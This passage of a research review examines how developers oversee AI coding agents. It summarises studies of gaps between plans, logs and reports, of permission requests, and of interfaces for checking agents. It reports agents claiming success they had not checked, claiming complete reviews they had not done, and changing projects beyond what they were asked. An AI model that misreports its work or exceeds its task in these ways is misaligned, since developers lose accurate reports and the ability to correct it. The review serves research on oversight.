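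Part of this correlation follows from the formulas. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, the log contains the plan, so the report shares with the log everything it shares with the plan, and the index cannot be above zero. The more planned steps the agent drops, the higher the index can go. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the three records, which hardly changed the result, but this adjustment does not remove the built-in link. They could find out how much of the drift is real by pairing each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session and recalculating the correlation.

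### The check that failed

The study used a language model to judge whether the log supported claims that simple matching rules could not classify. To check the model, the researchers judged 99 of these claims themselves without seeing its verdicts. The model had accepted 66 as supported, and the researchers accepted 36. They agreed with the model on 55 claims, not much more than would be expected by chance. One claim the researchers rejected was "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had searched the test files for text but never run them.

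Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion about how often reports contain false claims. Their hand-checked sample can't be used to estimate the rate either, because it excluded claims that were easy to match and was chosen to cover each kind of verdict. The result on omissions is more reliable, because a lenient model could only make reports look more complete than they were.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, used the same collection of sessions to answer this question. One of them compared 435 reports with the records of the work, and another verified the judgements. At least one claim was false or unsupported in 37 per cent of the reports. They call such claims unfaithful. Their study checked what the agent had done, whereas the tests of reasoning traces looked for what had caused an answer.

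A separate part of the study examined 339 claims that agents had taken back when users challenged them. In 69 per cent, the agent had overstated its success. In one session, a user reported that a program could not find its database tables. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this ensured the tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had never checked that its edit worked. It discovered only when challenged that its routine threw away every database command, because each one began with a comment. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out such problems.

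Yang and colleagues also built an automatic checker by giving a language model their list of common reporting errors. It scored 93 per cent on a combined measure of accuracy, while the same model scored about 80 per cent when given only a one-line question. The failed check had used a smaller model, so automatic checking may still work, but the failure shows that a checker has to be tested before anyone relies on it.

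### When leaving things out is a fault

A report that mentioned all 59 actions would be about as tedious as the log. A colleague who had fixed the date bug would not list every file she opened, and leaving out most actions can be good recipient design. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. This is weak evidence that omission is harmless, because developers cannot correct problems they have not noticed.

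The omission score also gives every action equal weight. An agent that leaves out a file it read briefly gets the same score as one that leaves out its deletion of a failing test, even though only the deletion would change what the developer does next.

The developer's request matters too. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents sets of files to review and asked them to report how they had scoped the work. They tested twelve models in 1,140 runs and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 68 per cent of runs. Of these incomplete runs, agents admitted the gap in 20 per cent, did not mention it in 27.5 per cent, and claimed a complete review in 53 per cent.

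Silence about unread files is a fault here, because someone who asks for a full review and hears nothing about gaps will assume there were none. Grok-4.6 left the gap unmentioned in 54 of its 82 incomplete reviews and falsely claimed full coverage in only 8. Claude Opus 5 always said something about its coverage, but falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews. A test that counted only false statements would make Grok-4.6 look much better, though its users would often have been left with the same wrong impression. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

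Short tasks may give agents less occasion to overstate their work. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes tests in small repositories where agents could take a shortcut that made the work look finished. Most of the 14 set-ups never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut.

Admissions of failure appear to be more reliable than claims of success. In two of the task types in *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, researchers found nine unsupported reports, all of which claimed that the task was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. The numbers are small, but a developer with little time should probably spend it checking reports of success.

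The developer may not be the only reader of the report. Yang and colleagues point out that when work continues in a new session, the next agent depends on records of what the last one did. That agent may need to know about two failed approaches that the developer would skip. A short report for her and separate notes for the next agent would probably suit both better than one message.

### Asking for permission

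Many coding agents also ask the developer for permission before they edit a file or run a command. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about these requests and then surveyed 115.

Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them, and 21 per cent said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of requests, according to a figure the study cites. The interviews suggest that fatigue is part of the reason, though most requests may also deserve approval. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that treats repeated approval as a lasting preference.

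Bellotti and Edwards wanted a system to ask more often when it was less sure of people's intentions. Developers also consider how much damage an action could do. Almost all the developers surveyed were more willing to let an agent read than to grant it other kinds of access, and 77 per cent looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The researchers suggest that a request should show whether the developer could undo the action and how.

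Asking only about irreversible actions would greatly reduce the interruptions. In the 5,851 sessions, 1,148 actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. An agent that asked only about these would interrupt on average about once every 310 actions, or once every five sessions. But a search for known commands would miss other serious actions, such as sending customer data to an outside service. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes a broader rule, that agents should involve people before consequential changes that are difficult to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when an action affects someone other than the person who delegated the work.

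Refusing a request can also cause misunderstanding. One developer refused several requests from an agent while they were debugging a program. The agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and he could not tell whether this approach respected the limits he had set. If a developer refuses to let an agent open a file of passwords, she may mean only that the file is private, or that the agent should not attempt anything that needs a password. A "deny" button does not let her specify which she means. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people refuse either one action or a whole approach.

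An agent's permissions can also be wider than its task. Another developer asked an agent to change one project but gave it access to the entire workspace. The agent changed other projects too, which its permissions allowed but the developer had not requested.

### How developers check the work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits for the agent in advance, worked out plans with it and reviewed the results. They rarely watched it work, probably in part because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

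Many reviewers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done. One, who looked at the plan and the result, said, "I don't care what it does in between." The session study gives reason to doubt this habit, since agents dropped more than a quarter of their planned steps. Comparing the report with the plan may not reveal the problem either, since the two match perfectly in the date example.

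Developers also relied on passing tests, which are quicker to read than code, but this works only if the tests are good. *FeatureArc* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents add features to software in stages and write their own tests. The agents' own tests passed at the end of 74 per cent of stages. Only 53 per cent of those stages then passed the benchmark's hidden tests, compared with 50 per cent of all stages. When the previous stage had failed, only 24.5 per cent of the stages that ended with the agents' own tests passing were correct. One of the developers interviewed thought that people could safely ignore the code if they took full responsibility for the tests, which is a much stronger condition than the agent reporting that its own tests pass.

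Developers also commonly spot-checked the agent's work by skimming summaries, looking over function names, or asking the agent for a diagram. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as necessary, because nobody can inspect everything an agent does and still save time by using it. For serious software, though, one developer read and approved every line, because he was answerable for the code even if an agent had written it, and colleagues at meetings would make decisions that relied on him knowing exactly how it worked.

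### Displays that raise confidence

In the permissions survey, 58 per cent of developers wanted lasting logs of the agent's activity, but 42 per cent said they sometimes reduced or skipped their review of its reasoning because they were short of time, tired or given too much information. A clearer display is an obvious remedy.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, people saw the agent's steps in full, with summaries. One task was to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it, and only three people noticed.

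The second study compared shorter displays. People recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent when they saw a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each display came with different tasks. People who missed an error often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent looked up prices and added them without showing that one price was a guess.

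For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record of steps. People who spotted a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds to do so, compared with 271 using the ordinary display. Overall accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, rating their confidence at 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. The size of this effect is very uncertain because the study had so few participants.

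The checklist may have contributed to the misplaced confidence. The researchers filled it in from the agent's own description of its work, so if the agent had wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, people saw a green tick. Designers who make an unreliable account easier to read may also make people more likely to believe it.

### Going back to a wrong step

Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, interviewed 12 users of coding agents, who questioned whether the agents' own summaries were reliable. The researchers therefore built their display, VibeTrace, from recorded actions. It draws a session as a branching diagram, marks failed actions in red, and lets the user open any step to see what the agent did and the result.

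The user can also go back to an earlier step, add an instruction and have the agent continue from there. One person asked for a web page that suggested meals. The agent settled on the features and then built the page in colours he disliked. He went back to the point before it started building and told it to agree the design with him first. The agent kept the earlier work on features and asked him about style. Restarting the session would have discarded that work, and if he had complained at the end, the agent would have had to revise a finished page.

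Twenty people answered questions about ten recorded sessions, such as where an error had occurred or what had caused it. They were right 95 per cent of the time with VibeTrace and 76 per cent with ordinary text logs, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100. This is good evidence that the diagram helps people find problems they are asked about, but not that they would notice a problem unprompted, as they would have to at work.

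There is less evidence on steering. Eight experienced users tried the system and liked it, but no controlled study compared going back to a step with giving a correction in the usual way. VibeTrace also turns corrections into written instructions for later tasks. With these instructions, an agent passed 68 per cent of its runs on test problems instead of 65 per cent. The corrections came from the benchmark's software, not from people. Returning to an earlier point in the diagram also would not recall an email that the agent had already sent.

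### Showing what a change touches

A developer can understand every step an agent took and still not know what else in the program its change affects. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents a display designed for this problem, which shows the program as a graph. Each part is labelled by what it does, such as tracking a budget or detecting duplicate payments, and arrows show how the parts work together. Parts blink while the agent is working on them and stay highlighted after it changes them. The developer can select a part and request a change there, or use the chat as usual.

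The researchers randomly assigned 16 developers to work with the graph or with chat alone. All of them completed the three tasks, which built on one another. In a test of how well they understood the features they had added, the median score was 6.0 out of 16 with the graph and 5.5 without, which is little evidence of a difference. People with the graph earned more of their points for explaining how parts were related, and fewer for saying exactly where the code was.

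The clearest difference was that developers with chat alone took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while those with the graph took about the same time throughout. Perhaps the graph saved them from having to work out the program's structure again for each task. Developers with the graph also trusted the agent slightly less, with a median of 17 on a scale from 4 to 20, compared with 18 for those with chat alone. Each group had only eight people, so these results need repeating.

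People who had the graph still directed the agent mainly through chat, which they used for 43 of their 47 requests. All eight participants admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. The tasks came with tests that visibly passed, which gave them an easy reason to move on.

VibeTrace is more useful for finding where an agent went wrong and changing its course, and Vibe-GUIDE is more useful for judging where a change fits in the program. VibeTrace's diagram comes from recorded actions, but Vibe-GUIDE uses a language model to identify the parts of the program and their connections, so its graph could be wrong. The study did not measure how often it was wrong.

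Neither evaluation tested whether people could catch a false claim in the closing report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claim about a result, such as "the bug is fixed", when the log contains no action that checked it. In the date example, the log shows two edits after the last test run. The software could also detect this without a second language model and add a warning beside the claim about the tests, advising the developer to run them again.
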